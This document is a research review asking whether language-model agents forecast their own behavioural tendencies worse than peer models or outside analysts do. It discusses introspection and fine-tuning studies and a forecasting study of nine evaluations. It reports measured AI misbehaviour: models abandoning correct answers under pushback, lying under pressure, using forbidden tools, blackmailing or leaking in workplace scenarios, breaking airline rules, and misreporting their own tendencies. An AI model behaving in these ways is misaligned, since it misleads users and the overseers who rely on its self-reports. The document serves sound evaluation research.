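# Do language-model agents know their own behavioural tendencies less well than other agents do?

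## What is compared, and what would count as a gap

A language-model agent is a language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, together with the instructions, memory and tools that let it carry out tasks. People who deploy agents want to know how those agents will behave, but tests cover only a small part of the situations an agent will meet. It is also easy to ask the agent itself, or another agent that has read its transcripts or worked alongside it. Researchers have begun to measure how well both kinds of answer match what agents do.

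Suppose an engineer asks a support agent that answers customers' factual questions how often it drops a correct answer when a customer insists, without giving a reason, that the answer is wrong. The agent replies that it never does. The engineer then gives a few hundred of its transcripts to a reviewing agent and asks the same question about the support agent. The reviewer replies that the support agent often drops correct answers. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) reports a similar denial from a real model. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, forecast a rate of 0% for every academic subject it was asked about, but the measured rate varied by subject.

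Whether this shows that the reviewer knows the support agent better than the support agent knows itself depends on what information each had and how their answers are scored.

### Terms

A behavioural tendency is how often an agent does a certain thing in a certain kind of situation. The tendency here is giving up a correct answer under pushback. Some personality psychologists define tendencies in people the same way. *Knowing Me, Knowing You* (Vazire and Mehl, 2008) measures what a person is like by the frequency of their everyday acts, because an observer can count acts, while people can disagree about what would disprove a description like "agreeable".

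A self-report is an agent's own statement of how it behaves or would behave. A peer report is another agent's statement about that agent, based on reading its record or interacting with it. Two agents can run on the same model, so a peer may differ from the agent it describes only in its instructions and memory.

The "you" in the engineer's question is more ambiguous than it would be with a person. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) lists five possible referents: the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), the single running instance, the family of related models, a goal, and a set of preferences. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) reports a list of six, including a character and the model together with its surrounding software. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) distinguishes a persona that lasts for part of one conversation from the same persona across all the model's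 conversations in which it appears.

A question about an agent's behaviour can refer to several things, the most important being the model's weights, the configured agent and the current conversation. Suppose a model gives way in 50% of cases without special instructions, but in 10% when instructed to keep to an answer until it sees new evidence. "I give way half the time" would then be true of the model but not of the agent with those instructions. An agent that has already backed down twice in one conversation may behave differently again. The reviewer's transcripts all come from the configured agent, so its report describes that agent. The support agent may be answering from something it learned in training about its model or about AI systems in general. Both answers could be right about different things, so a comparison is fair only if the question specifies which one it is about.

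### Four comparisons

The simplest comparison is between the self-report and behaviour. The engineer counts and finds that the support agent gives way in 40% of cases, so the agent's answer of "never" was wrong. But this doesn't show whether anyone else would have predicted the behaviour better. The reviewer's "often" might have meant 80%, which is also off by 40 percentage points.

Now suppose the support agent had answered 40%, and had given the same figure when the engineer asked about capable AI agents in general. A simpler explanation for its accuracy than self-knowledge would be that it has a fair idea of what AI agents are like and happens to be typical. Its answer to the general question, the generic report, serves as a control. A self-report that fits the agent's behaviour no better than the generic report contains no useful knowledge of that particular agent.

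A third comparison, unlike the other two, involves a second agent. It sets the self-report against the forecast of an outsider with the same record. This tests for privileged access, meaning information about a model that is available to the model but not to an outside observer with the same data. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) takes the idea from the philosophy of mind and illustrates it with hunger, which you know in yourself in a way nobody else can.

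*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) counts a model as introspecting only if it learns about its internal states by a process more reliable than any a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. The paper gives the example of an experimenter who takes a sleeping subject's temperature and then shows the subject the thermometer. The subject can now correctly say whether they have a fever, but so can anyone else who reads the thermometer.

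Their experiment concerned sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. Four models from OpenAI and Google each wrote a sentence and judged whether their own temperature was high or low. Other models made the same judgement from the prompt and the sentence. The writers were no more accurate than the other models, and neither group did better than chance. When the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence, the writers nearly always answered "high", even when the temperature was low. Because temperature is a setting and not a behavioural tendency, the result doesn't settle the support agent's case. A similar experiment could test that case by giving both agents the same transcripts and comparing the accuracy of their forecasts.

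Without an outsider's predictions for comparison, it is easy to credit a model with too much self-knowledge. Earlier researchers asked models to predict labels computed from the models' own internal activity, and took success as a sign of introspection. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) trained simple classifiers that had access only to the input, and these did as well as the models or better. They add that even privileged access would not be introspection in the strong sense, which requires a model to represent its own states as states. A reader who only wants to know whose forecast to trust can ignore that stricter requirement.

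The remaining comparison is with a peer that has interacted with the agent. In *Beyond Self-Reports* (Huang and Hadfi, 2025), observer agents talk with a subject agent and then rate its personality. This comparison is closest to what happens when agents work together, but it mixes how much the peer has seen with how well it predicts. The peer may remember a month of joint work, while the agent begins every conversation with an empty memory. If the peer's report is then more accurate, the reason may be simply that it has seen more. If an outsider with the same record as the agent is more accurate, a fuller record cannot be the reason, though better forecasting can be.

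Only the last two comparisons, with the equally informed outsider and with the peer that has dealt with the agent, directly test whether agents know themselves less well than others know them. The other kinds of comparison can show that self-reports are poor or generic, but not that peers do better.

### Three measures of accuracy

Suppose the engineer has measured how often the support agent actually gives way in four situations, and has both the agent's and a peer's forecast for each.

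| Situation | True rate | Self-forecast | Peer forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer expresses doubt | 10% | 0% | 30% |
| Customer repeats the objection | 30% | 20% | 30% |
| Customer claims to be an expert | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| Customer cites a made-up source | 70% | 60% | 50% |
| **Mean absolute error** | | 10 points | 10 points |
| **Signed bias** | | −10 points | 0 points |
| **Correlation** | | 1.00 | 0.89 |

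Mean absolute error is the average size of the misses, regardless of direction. The agent misses by 10 points every time. The peer misses by 20, 0, 0 and 20 points, which also averages 10, so the two tie on this measure.

Signed bias is the average of the forecast minus the true rate across situations, so it preserves the direction of the errors. The agent's bias is −10 because it understates every rate. The peer overstates the rate in one situation and understates it in another, and these errors cancel to give a bias of zero.

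Correlation, written r, measures whether the forecasts rise and fall with the true rates, ignoring their overall level. The true rates are −30, −10, +10 and +30 points from their average, and the peer's forecasts are −10, −10, +10 and +10 points from their own average. The products of the paired distances sum to 800. The squared distances sum to 2,000 for the true rates and 400 for the forecasts, so r = 800 / √(2,000 × 400) ≈ 0.89. The self-forecast moves exactly in step with the true rates, so its r is 1.00.

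Whether the agent or the peer knows better depends on what the forecasts are for. An engineer choosing the situations in which a human should check the answers should use the agent's forecasts, because they rank the situations perfectly. An engineer who wants the average rate across the four situations should use the peer's, which give the true 40% where the agent's give 30%. The agent's error is easier to correct, since adding 10 points to each forecast removes it entirely. No such adjustment helps the peer, which gave the same figure for a situation at 10% and another at 30%. But the engineer can make the correction only after measuring some behaviour, and people usually ask an agent about itself because they have not done so.

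Forecasting "never" every time does badly on all three measures. The mean error here is 40 points, all of it from understatement, and the correlation is undefined because the forecasts do not vary. Blandfort and Pawar score such forecasts as zero.

### A design that would answer the question

To settle the question, an experimenter would have each agent describe itself and every other agent. Ten agents would produce a hundred descriptions, ten of them self-reports and ninety peer reports. For each agent, all ten, including the agent itself, would read the same past transcripts of it and predict how often it would show each behaviour in new situations. The experimenter would then run the agents in those situations and count how often each behaviour occurred.

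The full grid, in which every agent reports on itself and on every other agent, is necessary because some agents forecast better than others. Suppose agent A's forecasts correlate with behaviour at 0.7 whichever agent they are about, and agent B's at 0.4. Neither agent has special knowledge or ignorance of itself. But A's reports are more accurate than B's on both agents, so A would seem to know itself unusually well if we compared only the reports on A, and B unusually badly if we compared only the reports on B. Across the full grid, self-reports and peer reports both average 0.55, so there is no gap. Some agents are also easier to predict than others, and the full grid cancels that difference in the same way.

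The grid also gives the self-advantage, which is how much better an agent's answers about itself fit its own behaviour than the other agents' behaviour. If B's description of itself fits A as well as it fits B, the description is generic, even if it is accurate.

The forecasts have to concern later behaviour, since a reporter could otherwise copy the rates from the transcripts. The described agent must not see the forecasts while it is being tested, because an agent that can still read its own claim that it never gives way might act accordingly. Whoever scores the behaviour also has to be independent of the reporters. Vazire and Mehl make this point about research on people, where many studies had checked self-ratings against other self-ratings, which gave self-raters an advantage. The same problem would arise with agents if a language model that wrote some of the forecasts also judged which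 replies count as giving way.

The experimenter also needs to run enough trials. If the true rate is 30%, the rate measured over ten trials will typically be off by about 14 points through chance alone, which is more than either forecaster's errors in the table. With a hundred trials, it will typically be off by less than 5 points.

A second round could then stop giving the agents equal records and let each use only what it has seen while working. If peers are more accurate than the agent itself in that round but not in the earlier one, their advantage comes from better information. Few studies of language models directly compare self-reports and peer reports of the same agent, and fewer still keep the records equal.

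### The human research that prompted the question

Psychologists have asked the same thing about people for decades. Vazire (2010), in *Who Knows What About a Person?*, proposed that people judge themselves more accurately than others do on traits that are hard for others to observe, such as anxiety, and less accurately on traits that carry praise or blame, such as intelligence. She had 165 people rate themselves and collected ratings of them from friends and strangers. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Others may know us better than we know ourselves, study finds* (2010), she checked the ratings against an IQ test, a group discussion without a leader, and a stressful two-minute speech on camera. Self-ratings were more accurate for anxiety and friends' ratings for intellect, while even strangers rated extraversion as accurately as the participants themselves did. Overall,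 the people closest to the participants knew them about as well as they knew themselves.

In this work, as in the table, ratings could be biased and still rank people accurately. In an account for the Association for Psychological Science, Vazire reports that close others often rate traits such as intelligence and looks more favourably than people rate themselves. Close others still placed the brighter people above the less bright, while self-ratings had almost no relation to reality.

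The largest body of evidence is a set of meta-analyses by Connelly and Ones (2010), in *An Other Perspective on Personality*, which cover 44,178 people. Observers' ratings of a person's conscientiousness correlated at .41 with academic achievement, against .25 and .18 for self-ratings in two earlier reviews. For job performance, the correlations were .29 for observers' ratings and .20 for self-ratings. The two sources predicted first impressions on strangers about equally well. The observer figures rest on only nine samples for achievement and seven for job performance, and the self-ratings came from separate studies of different people, so the size of the observers' advantage is uncertain. One explanation for the advantage is that colleagues and teachers see people in the setting where their performance is measured. But in *A Narrower Scope or a Clearer Lens for Personality*, a study of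 97 people, even acquaintances who knew them only outside work predicted their performance better than they did themselves, which suggests that the setting is not the full explanation.

Emily Balcetis and David Dunning studied how people predict particular acts. They described a research assistant spilling a box of jigsaw pieces and asked students who would help. The students put their own chance of helping at about 90%, whether they were alone or in a group. They expected 72% of other students to help when alone and 50% in a group. *The paradox of knowing* (Dunning, 2013) reports that in the real situation helping fell from 50% alone to 23% in a group. The students overestimated how often everyone would help, but they predicted the group's effect on others and not on themselves. *Why we're better at predicting other people's behaviour than our own* (Jarrett, 2012) describes the same pattern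 in the pair's experiments on charity and cheating.

Here too, the answer can depend on the measure. In a study of voting that Dunning recounts, 90% of students said they would vote, peers who knew a few facts about them predicted 67%, and 61% voted. But in a similar study, self-predictions and peer predictions distinguished voters from non-voters about equally well, with correlations of .51 and .48.

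None of this necessarily holds for language models. People judge their own anxiety well because they feel it and others do not. An agent's nearest equivalent may be the working notes it writes before it answers, but an experimenter can show those to another agent word for word. People also remember their own past, whereas an agent may have no access to its earlier conversations unless somebody supplies them.

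Vazire argues that people judge their own intelligence poorly because they have a lot at stake in it. A language model might favour answers that reflect well on it without any such motive, because of the text and feedback it was trained on. Not everyone shows this bias. Dunning describes a summer school on Mallorca where British children gave away far fewer sweets than they had predicted, while Spanish children gave away about as many as they had predicted.

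An agent's peers also differ from a person's friends in that they may run on the same model as the agent, or on models trained on much the same text, and so may share its mistakes about itself. Huang and Hadfi found that their agents only partly resembled people. Self-reports and observers agreed least on openness, as they often do in people, but agreement on neuroticism was not low, contrary to what human studies would lead one to expect.

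## Fine-tuning experiments on whether a model predicts itself better than another model can

The strongest evidence that a language model has an advantage in describing itself comes from fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on chosen examples. Researchers fine-tune two models on the same kind of examples of how one of them behaves, then ask both to predict that model's behaviour on prompts neither has seen. This compares the model with an equally informed outsider. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) set out the test that most later studies reuse or dispute.

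### How the test works

A model might complete "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji". In a separate conversation, Binder and colleagues ask the model what the second character of its answer would be if it received that prompt (here, "u"). They ask for a property of the answer because a model asked for the answer itself could ignore the hypothetical and just complete the sentence. The model must reply immediately, without writing out any reasoning, so it can't write "Fuji" and then read off the letter.

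Other questions were whether the model's next number in a sequence would be even, or whether the model would pick the more wealth-seeking of two options. To score a prediction, the researchers ran the model on the original prompt without randomness in its word choice.

Before fine-tuning, models predicted their own behaviour about as accurately as if they had always guessed the most common answer to that type of question. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on kinds of prompt not included in the training. For example, a model might be trained to predict the second character of its completions of Wikipedia sentences, then be tested on lists of animals. The average accuracy of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

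That gain could come from patterns in the examples, which any model could learn. To test this, the researchers trained a second model to predict the first, using the same number and mix of examples. Fine-tuning the first model to predict its own behaviour also changes that behaviour, so they took the second model's examples from the first model after its fine-tuning, which if anything favoured the second model.

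Llama might predict its own behaviour better than GPT-4o does only because it is the better forecaster in general, so Binder and colleagues trained each model in a pair to predict both itself and the other.

### What Binder and colleagues found

Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, trained to predict Llama, reached 31.8%. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with 49.4% accuracy, while Llama, trained to predict GPT-4o, reached 36.6%. On average, the models were about 15 points more accurate about themselves than about each other. GPT-4 also had an advantage in predicting itself, but the older GPT-3.5's advantage was only 0.8 points.

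More examples did not close the gap. GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off after about 10,000 examples, at 35.2%.

Another result is harder to explain by patterns in the training data. If a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, then when asked to predict the second character of its answer, it should say "a" 70% of the time. The training examples contained only the model's most likely answer, so they held no information about such percentages. On lists of animals, self-training still cut the average gap between Llama's predicted and actual percentages from 23.0 points to 8.7, while cross-training cut it only to 21.3. Llama's improvement was smaller on other properties.

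The researchers then took the GPT-4o model that had been trained to predict itself and changed its behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This second round of training included no questions about what GPT-4o would now do. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If the model had only memorised facts about itself, it should have kept predicting the old behaviour.

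Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found a similar effect in Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba. They trained it on labels collected beforehand to say how its answer would change if they removed part of the prompt, such as a hint. The training shifted the model's behaviour a little, so some labels went out of date. Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation fitted the new behaviour in 79% of cases for hints on multiple-choice questions, 82% for moral judgements of people posting on Reddit, and 63% for refusals. These results came from training that also penalised the model for drifting far from its original behaviour. Without the penalty, the explanations fitted the old behaviour better.

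Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself, working out what it would say, here "Fuji", and then the second letter, before it produces any text. This would explain why its predictions change when its behaviour does, since the simulation uses the model as it is after the change.

### Where the advantage disappears

If models predict themselves by self-simulation, they should fail when the response is too long to work out in one go, and they do. Trained models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of the main character in a story, or the length of their own response. They also struggled to predict the third word of their output.

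The most relevant result for the support agent is about giving way under pressure. Binder and colleagues trained models to predict whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would change their answer. Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 74.5% of the time, well above the 50% baseline. GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, was correct 76.5% of the time, so Llama predicted this tendency in itself no better than another model could.

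Self-training also did not consistently improve performance on other tests of self-knowledge, except for one task much like those in the training. The researchers acknowledge that the successful predictions have no practical use, because anyone who wants to know the second character of a model's answer can run the model.

### Tendencies that training put there

A tendency such as writing insecure code is closer to what people want to know about an agent. In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to behave in particular ways, one of which was writing insecure code, and then asked the models to describe themselves. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) report in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* that models trained to write such code could describe the behaviour, with statements like "The code I write is insecure".

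This compares self-report with behaviour but does not include a peer model. Another model that had read the same code might have described the code's author just as well. The three critics also suggest that the original training text may already link unsafe code with talk of producing it, so the model could arrive at the description by association.

In an experiment that Singh and colleagues review, Plunkett and colleagues made guessing harder by training models to make choices according to randomly drawn preferences, then asking about those preferences in a separate conversation. Random preferences can't be guessed from common sense, and untrained models' answers were unrelated to them (correlations of .10 and −.01). Singh and colleagues accept that the trained models' reports were informative, but point out that the models could have retrieved a fact about their preferences stored during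 training, without monitoring how they make decisions.

Whom to ask about a model's preferences depends partly on how well an outsider could have identified them. Plunkett and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to the trained models' choices, and the preferences it recovered correlated with the intended ones at .84 and .87. An observer with a good record of choices could therefore have learned the preferences well without asking anyone.

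*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) suggests that such self-reports need little training. Qwen3-8B was fine-tuned on 500 questions to begin its answers with arbitrary words. It could then report which word it would begin with, although it had not been trained on that question. Here too, no second model was trained on the same examples.

### An advantage shared with similar models

Song, Mahowald and Hu object that Binder's two-way test doesn't account for how similar the models are. GPT-4o and Llama had different training data and behave differently. Each might predict itself well because its guesses resemble its own behaviour, and a near-copy of it might do equally well. Running the test in both directions rules out a difference in general ability, but it doesn't rule out an advantage from this similarity.

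The researchers' own experiment used 21 open models, including some that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. For pairs of sentences or words, they measured which one each model gave the higher probability, then asked the model which was better. A model's answers did not match its own probabilities better than they matched those of a near-copy, as they should if models can introspect. The more alike two models were, the more closely one model's answers matched the other's probabilities. Once the researchers allowed for this similarity, a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than expected.

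These models weren't trained to predict themselves, and Binder and colleagues also found little self-knowledge before training, so the null result doesn't contradict theirs. It does show that a stricter version of their test would need a cross-trained model that closely resembles the target.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) come close to running that version in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They trained several models to describe what particular patterns of internal activity in Llama-3.1-8B respond to, such as city names. On a 100-point scale, Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 on itself, its predecessor Llama-3-8B scored 77.0, and Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. The benefit extended to close relatives of Llama-3.1-8B, and models whose internal activity resembled Llama-3.1-8B's generally did better. The set-up may account for part of this, because the researchers fed Llama-3.1-8B's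 activity directly into the model describing it, and a close relative can interpret that activity more easily.

This matters for agents because a peer may run on the same model as the agent it describes. The peer should then share any advantage in predicting the agent that comes from the model's weights. That advantage would help both of them predict the agent better than an outsider running on a different model, but it would not help the agent predict itself better than its peer does.

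### Two studies of the same pair of models

Li and colleagues also ran a two-way test of behaviour. They gave Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as "The answer is B", and allowed only a one-letter reply. They then trained each model to predict whether removing the hint would change the target's answer, and what the answer would then be. The table gives percentages for the full prediction and for the new answer, and a score out of 100 for whether the answer changes.

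| Model predicted | What the predictor must get right | Self-trained | Cross-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Whole prediction | 83.4 | 58.1 |
| | Whether the answer changes | 87.0 | 70.5 |
| | The answer without the hint | 90.6 | 71.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Whole prediction | 63.8 | 56.7 |
| | Whether the answer changes | 74.2 | 71.3 |
| | The answer without the hint | 75.3 | 67.8 |

Qwen and Llama, when trained to predict themselves, each did so better than the other model did, though the gap was much larger for Qwen. Averaged over the two, the gap for the whole prediction is about 16 points, close to the one Binder and colleagues found.

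Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, repeated the comparison with the same two models, Qwen and Llama, and found that the cross-trained model did as well as the self-trained one for both targets. Their questions came from behaviour in ordinary conversations. The model sees a conversation and the target's response, and has to predict whether a given edit would change the target's behaviour. In one case, Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They trained Qwen and Llama on 23,944 such questions about each target.

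Karvonen and colleagues are not sure why their result differs from Li's. They suggest that privileged access may be fragile, as Binder's failure to find it for hints would imply. They also suggest that their questions were too varied for the amount of training. Both models may have to learn how the target behaves in general before the self-trained model can benefit from any privileged access. Li's training set was about half the size, at 12,642 examples, but all of them concerned the same kind of hint.

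The length of the behaviour may also explain the difference. In Li's test a model could work out its own one-letter answer internally, just as it could work out "Fuji". Karvonen's targets wrote free text, and the right answer depended on how often something happened across many responses. Binder's failures on reviews and stories suggest that a model would have no advantage in predicting itself in Karvonen's test.

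The predictors also had different information. Karvonen's cross-trained model could read the target's response, while Li's received only the question and the hint. Another model can learn a lot about the target's thinking from a response, which may give the target itself little that it could not have worked out anyway. Repeating Karvonen's test with the responses hidden would show how much this matters.

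The yes-or-no format probably explains less. In Li's data, asking only whether the answer changes shrinks Llama's lead to 3 points but leaves Qwen's at more than 16. The choice of models can't explain the split, since the models were the same.

These differences suggest to me that a model predicts itself better than another model can when answers are short and responses are hidden, but Binder's null result on hints and follow-up questions does not fit this neatly.

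Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, had mixed results when they trained models to estimate how likely an edit to a prompt was to change an answer. Qwen predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did, which suggests that general ability mattered more than being the same model. But when they paired Qwen3-8B with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, they did find an advantage for self-prediction.

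Mayne and colleagues, in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), found an advantage for self-explanation without any fine-tuning. They measured how much an explanation of a target model's behaviour helped a separate model predict what the target would do. The target's own explanations helped more than those from models in other families, even stronger ones. Some targets could draw on private reasoning that the other models had not seen, but the effect also held for Google's Gemma 3 models, which do no such reasoning.

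### Untrained models against an outside reader

Karvonen and colleagues also tested a model that had no training in self-prediction, like the agents people usually question. A user asked the model whether somebody in a Reddit story had behaved badly, and added their own opinion. The model then had to say whether its verdict would have been different without that opinion. The verdict would have been different in half of the 300 cases.

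Before training, Qwen3-8B almost always answered yes and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B almost never did, so their answers gave no information about individual cases. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, given the larger model's transcripts, identified 32% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and wrongly flagged 3% of the others. Given the smaller model's transcripts, it identified 67% and wrongly flagged 12%.

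After training, Qwen3-8B caught 82% of its own cases with 9% false alarms, outperforming Opus. The larger Qwen still caught only 11%. Opus's lead over the untrained models may reflect general forecasting skill, because Opus is a different and more capable model and the Qwen models were not asked to judge it in return. Even so, an engineer would have got better predictions from Opus than from an agent whose model had not been trained for the task.

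### What should count as introspection

Part of the dispute is about definitions. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), Comsa and Shanahan proposed a "lightweight" definition, under which a model introspects if it correctly describes an internal state and that state helped to cause the description. A model that correctly guesses its sampling temperature from the style of a sentence it wrote would qualify.

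Song and colleagues ran their temperature experiment in reply to this proposal, which they reject because an outsider could make the same guess. They still accept that Binder and colleagues found evidence of privileged access in larger, fine-tuned models.

Binder et al.'s result may not count as privileged access under their own definition, which compares the model with outsiders who use no more computation than it does. An outsider who can run Llama on the prompt will get the second character of its response right every time, using about as much computation as Llama needs to predict it. The result counts as privileged access only if the outsider has a record of the model's behaviour but cannot run the model. A reviewing agent that has only transcripts is in that position, but the engineer who deployed the model can usually run it.

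Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, requires instead that the internal state cause the report without passing through text the model has already written. This criterion also excludes the temperature guess, but it doesn't require comparing the model with an outsider. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, still treats privileged access as a hypothesis and lists results on both sides.

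### One answer, an internal state and a tendency

Lindsey tested whether Claude models can detect changes to their internal states. Lindsey recorded the activity that a concept, such as text in capital letters, produces inside a model, and then added that activity while the model was doing something else. When asked whether it noticed an injected thought, Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes said it did and named the concept before its own text could have revealed it. At the best settings, it succeeded about 20% of the time. This is evidence of some access to internal states, but a model could notice such a state and still not know how often it gives in to customers.

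Each of Binder's successful tests concerns a single prompt. Even the percentages for "cat", "bear" and "bat" describe what a model would do if it received the same prompt many times. The support agent's 40% is an average over different customers, questions and objections. To estimate it by self-simulation, the agent would have to imagine a representative set of conversations, play each one through to the end, and count the outcomes. Binder and colleagues note that a model might predict its behaviour in concrete cases and still be unable to describe its more general aims.

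A model could also know a tendency without simulating its answers, as the models that described their insecure code may have done. But the knowledge has to come from somewhere, and a model may have no source for a tendency that nobody deliberately trained. Blandfort and Pawar therefore test prediction across many contexts, and treat it as a separate ability from simulating one's answer to a prompt. The two abilities may not develop together. The most capable models did best in Lindsey's experiments, but Blandfort and Pawar found no sign that more capable models are better at describing their own behaviour across contexts.

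## Forecasting behaviour across nine evaluations

Blandfort and Pawar ran the most direct controlled test so far of whether models know their own tendencies less well than others do. They measured how often each model showed a given behaviour in a range of situations, asked it to forecast those rates, and compared its forecasts with several outside forecasts, including one from a different model that had read the same record.

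The study covers nine behaviours, fifteen forecasting methods and twelve model configurations from six labs. Six configurations are small or mid-sized models. The other six are three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), each tested with reasoning off and with a little reasoning. None of the models had a memory of earlier work, so each could draw only on its training and on what the researchers showed it.

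### How the forecasts are scored

One of the nine tests is close to the engineer's question about the support agent. It uses MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 57 subjects. The model answers a question, and a user then insists that a different option is correct. Each subject is a condition, and the model's rate for that condition is the share of its correct answers that it abandons.

Blandfort and Pawar then asked each model in how many of 100 such situations it would change its answer. Llama-3.3-70B always answered 0, even when the question was about a capable AI assistant instead of "you". After it read the exact test questions, its forecasts varied and correlated with its actual rates at +0.20. The average rate of the other models, which uses no data from Llama, correlated with Llama's actual rates at +0.37.

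The main score is this correlation across conditions. Even a perfect forecaster could not reach 1, because each rate is measured with only 20 questions per subject, and chance alone can easily put it off by 10 points or more. Blandfort and Pawar therefore simulated repeated measurements to estimate the highest correlation a forecaster could achieve, which they call the noise ceiling. It is the square root of the correlation between two repeats, so repeats that correlate at 0.81 give a ceiling of 0.9. They dropped any model-behaviour pair whose repeats correlated below 0.5, since noise would then make up more than half of the variation.

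They also held back 23 of the exam subjects. They used the other 34 to choose between versions of each method, then scored the chosen versions once on the 23. Before that scoring, they wrote down thirteen predictions. Nine were correct, one was partly correct and three were wrong.

Two more tests use the same exam. One measures accuracy, and the other measures how often a model picks an answer it believes is wrong because the exam offers more points for it. Others measure discrimination in decisions such as loans and parole, lying under pressure, and the use of a forbidden tool as pressure increases. Another uses fictional workplace scenarios from Anthropic, in which a model can blackmail someone, leak documents or let a person die. The last two simulate an airline customer who keeps demanding a change the rules forbid, and measure how often the model makes the change and how often it passes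 the customer to a human.

### From self-report to other models' behaviour

The table gives the average correlation for the main methods.

| Who or what supplies the forecast | What the forecast is based on | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | A description of the situation | +0.04 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | A description of the situation | +0.16 |
| The model, about itself | Its own measured rates in other conditions | +0.19 |
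| The model, about itself | The exact test questions | +0.24 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | The exact test questions | +0.28 |
| An outside analyst, about the model | The model's measured rates in other conditions | +0.28 |
| Other models, each about itself | The exact test questions | +0.35 |
| Other models' average behaviour | Their measured rates in the same conditions | +0.53 |

A plain self-report is almost useless for identifying which situations are risky. Models forecast better with more information. When they saw the exact questions, their forecasts about AI agents in general were at least as good as their forecasts about themselves. The difference was −0.03 (95% interval −0.10 to +0.03), so any benefit from asking a model about itself is likely very small.

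The general question still described the situation in the second person, so a model might have imagined itself there and reported its own behaviour as a typical assistant's. Blandfort and Pawar checked this by rewriting the descriptions in the third person, so that only the final question mentioned either "you" or a typical assistant. The correlations for the two versions then differed by 0.01, both with a bare description and with the exact questions.

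The +0.35 for other models' answers comes from averaging many models' forecasts, which cancels some of each model's individual errors. The average can therefore beat a model's own forecast even if no single other model's forecast would.

The self-advantage avoids this problem because it uses one model's answers at a time. When models could see the exact questions, their answers about themselves scored +0.27 against their own behaviour and +0.25 against other models' behaviour, a self-advantage of only 0.02. A model's description of itself was therefore almost as accurate for other models.

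The average behaviour of other models was by far the best predictor, but an engineer can seldom use it for an untested situation. It requires other models' rates in that situation, and anyone who can measure those can usually measure the support agent too. The average is more useful for showing how much of a model's behaviour is common to AI models in general.

Running the model on invented practice scenarios was the most expensive method and reached a correlation of only +0.14. On the workplace scenarios it reached +0.56, higher than any other method, but this fell to +0.27 when the researchers gave the scenario writer the exact test material. The new scenarios copied the look of the originals, such as an email inbox, but rarely recreated the pressure that had led models to misbehave.

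### An outside analyst with the same record

The comparison between the model and the outside analyst bears most directly on the question. The analyst was always Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model that was not among those tested. It received the tested model's name and the same list of measured rates that the model had received about itself, then forecast the rates for conditions not on the list.

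The analyst's forecasts did better than the models' own, with a correlation of +0.28 against +0.19 (models minus analyst −0.10, 95% interval −0.19 to −0.02). Both had the same record, so the analyst's advantage can't be explained by a fuller one.

However, the size of the lead varied widely between behaviours. This comparison excludes the workplace scenarios because the researchers kept all of them for the final test.

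| Behaviour | Model's own forecast | Analyst's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lying under pressure | +0.21 | +0.66 |
| Passing the customer to a human | +0.01 | +0.22 |
| Using a forbidden tool | +0.20 | +0.35 |
| Discrimination | −0.16 | −0.04 |
| Exam accuracy | +0.10 | +0.19 |
| Choosing points over the right answer | +0.44 | +0.48 |
| Giving way under pushback | +0.38 | +0.37 |
| Making a forbidden booking change | +0.15 | −0.12 |

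Lying under pressure accounts for more than half of the analyst's lead. Across the other seven behaviours, the simple average difference is about 0.05. The model and the analyst forecast giving way under pushback, the support agent's problem, equally well.

The analyst may also have won because it is a better forecaster in general. Nobody asked the tested models to forecast Claude Sonnet 4 in return. But Blandfort and Pawar ran a full grid with the six smaller models, in which each model read the record of every model, including itself, and forecast that model's remaining rates on five behaviours. This is close to the design that would settle the question for models with equal records.

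In the grid, models scored +0.24 when forecasting their own behaviour and +0.25 when forecasting each other's. When each model was compared only with itself, reading its own record instead of another model's made no difference on average, and changed the score by no more than 0.06 in either direction on any behaviour. Telling a model whose record it was reading made no difference either.

So the analyst's lead probably reflects skill at forecasting rather than a particular difficulty models have in predicting themselves. If models had such a difficulty, they should have forecast themselves worse than they forecast their peers. The analyst also seems to have forecast better than the models before seeing any record. Adding the record improved its forecasts by only 0.08, while the models' own forecasts improved by 0.13 when they received their records. When asked about the forbidden tool, for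 instance, every tested model denied that it or any other named model would use it. The analyst gave different rates for different situations, and for the most typical model these correlated with the real rates at up to +0.83.

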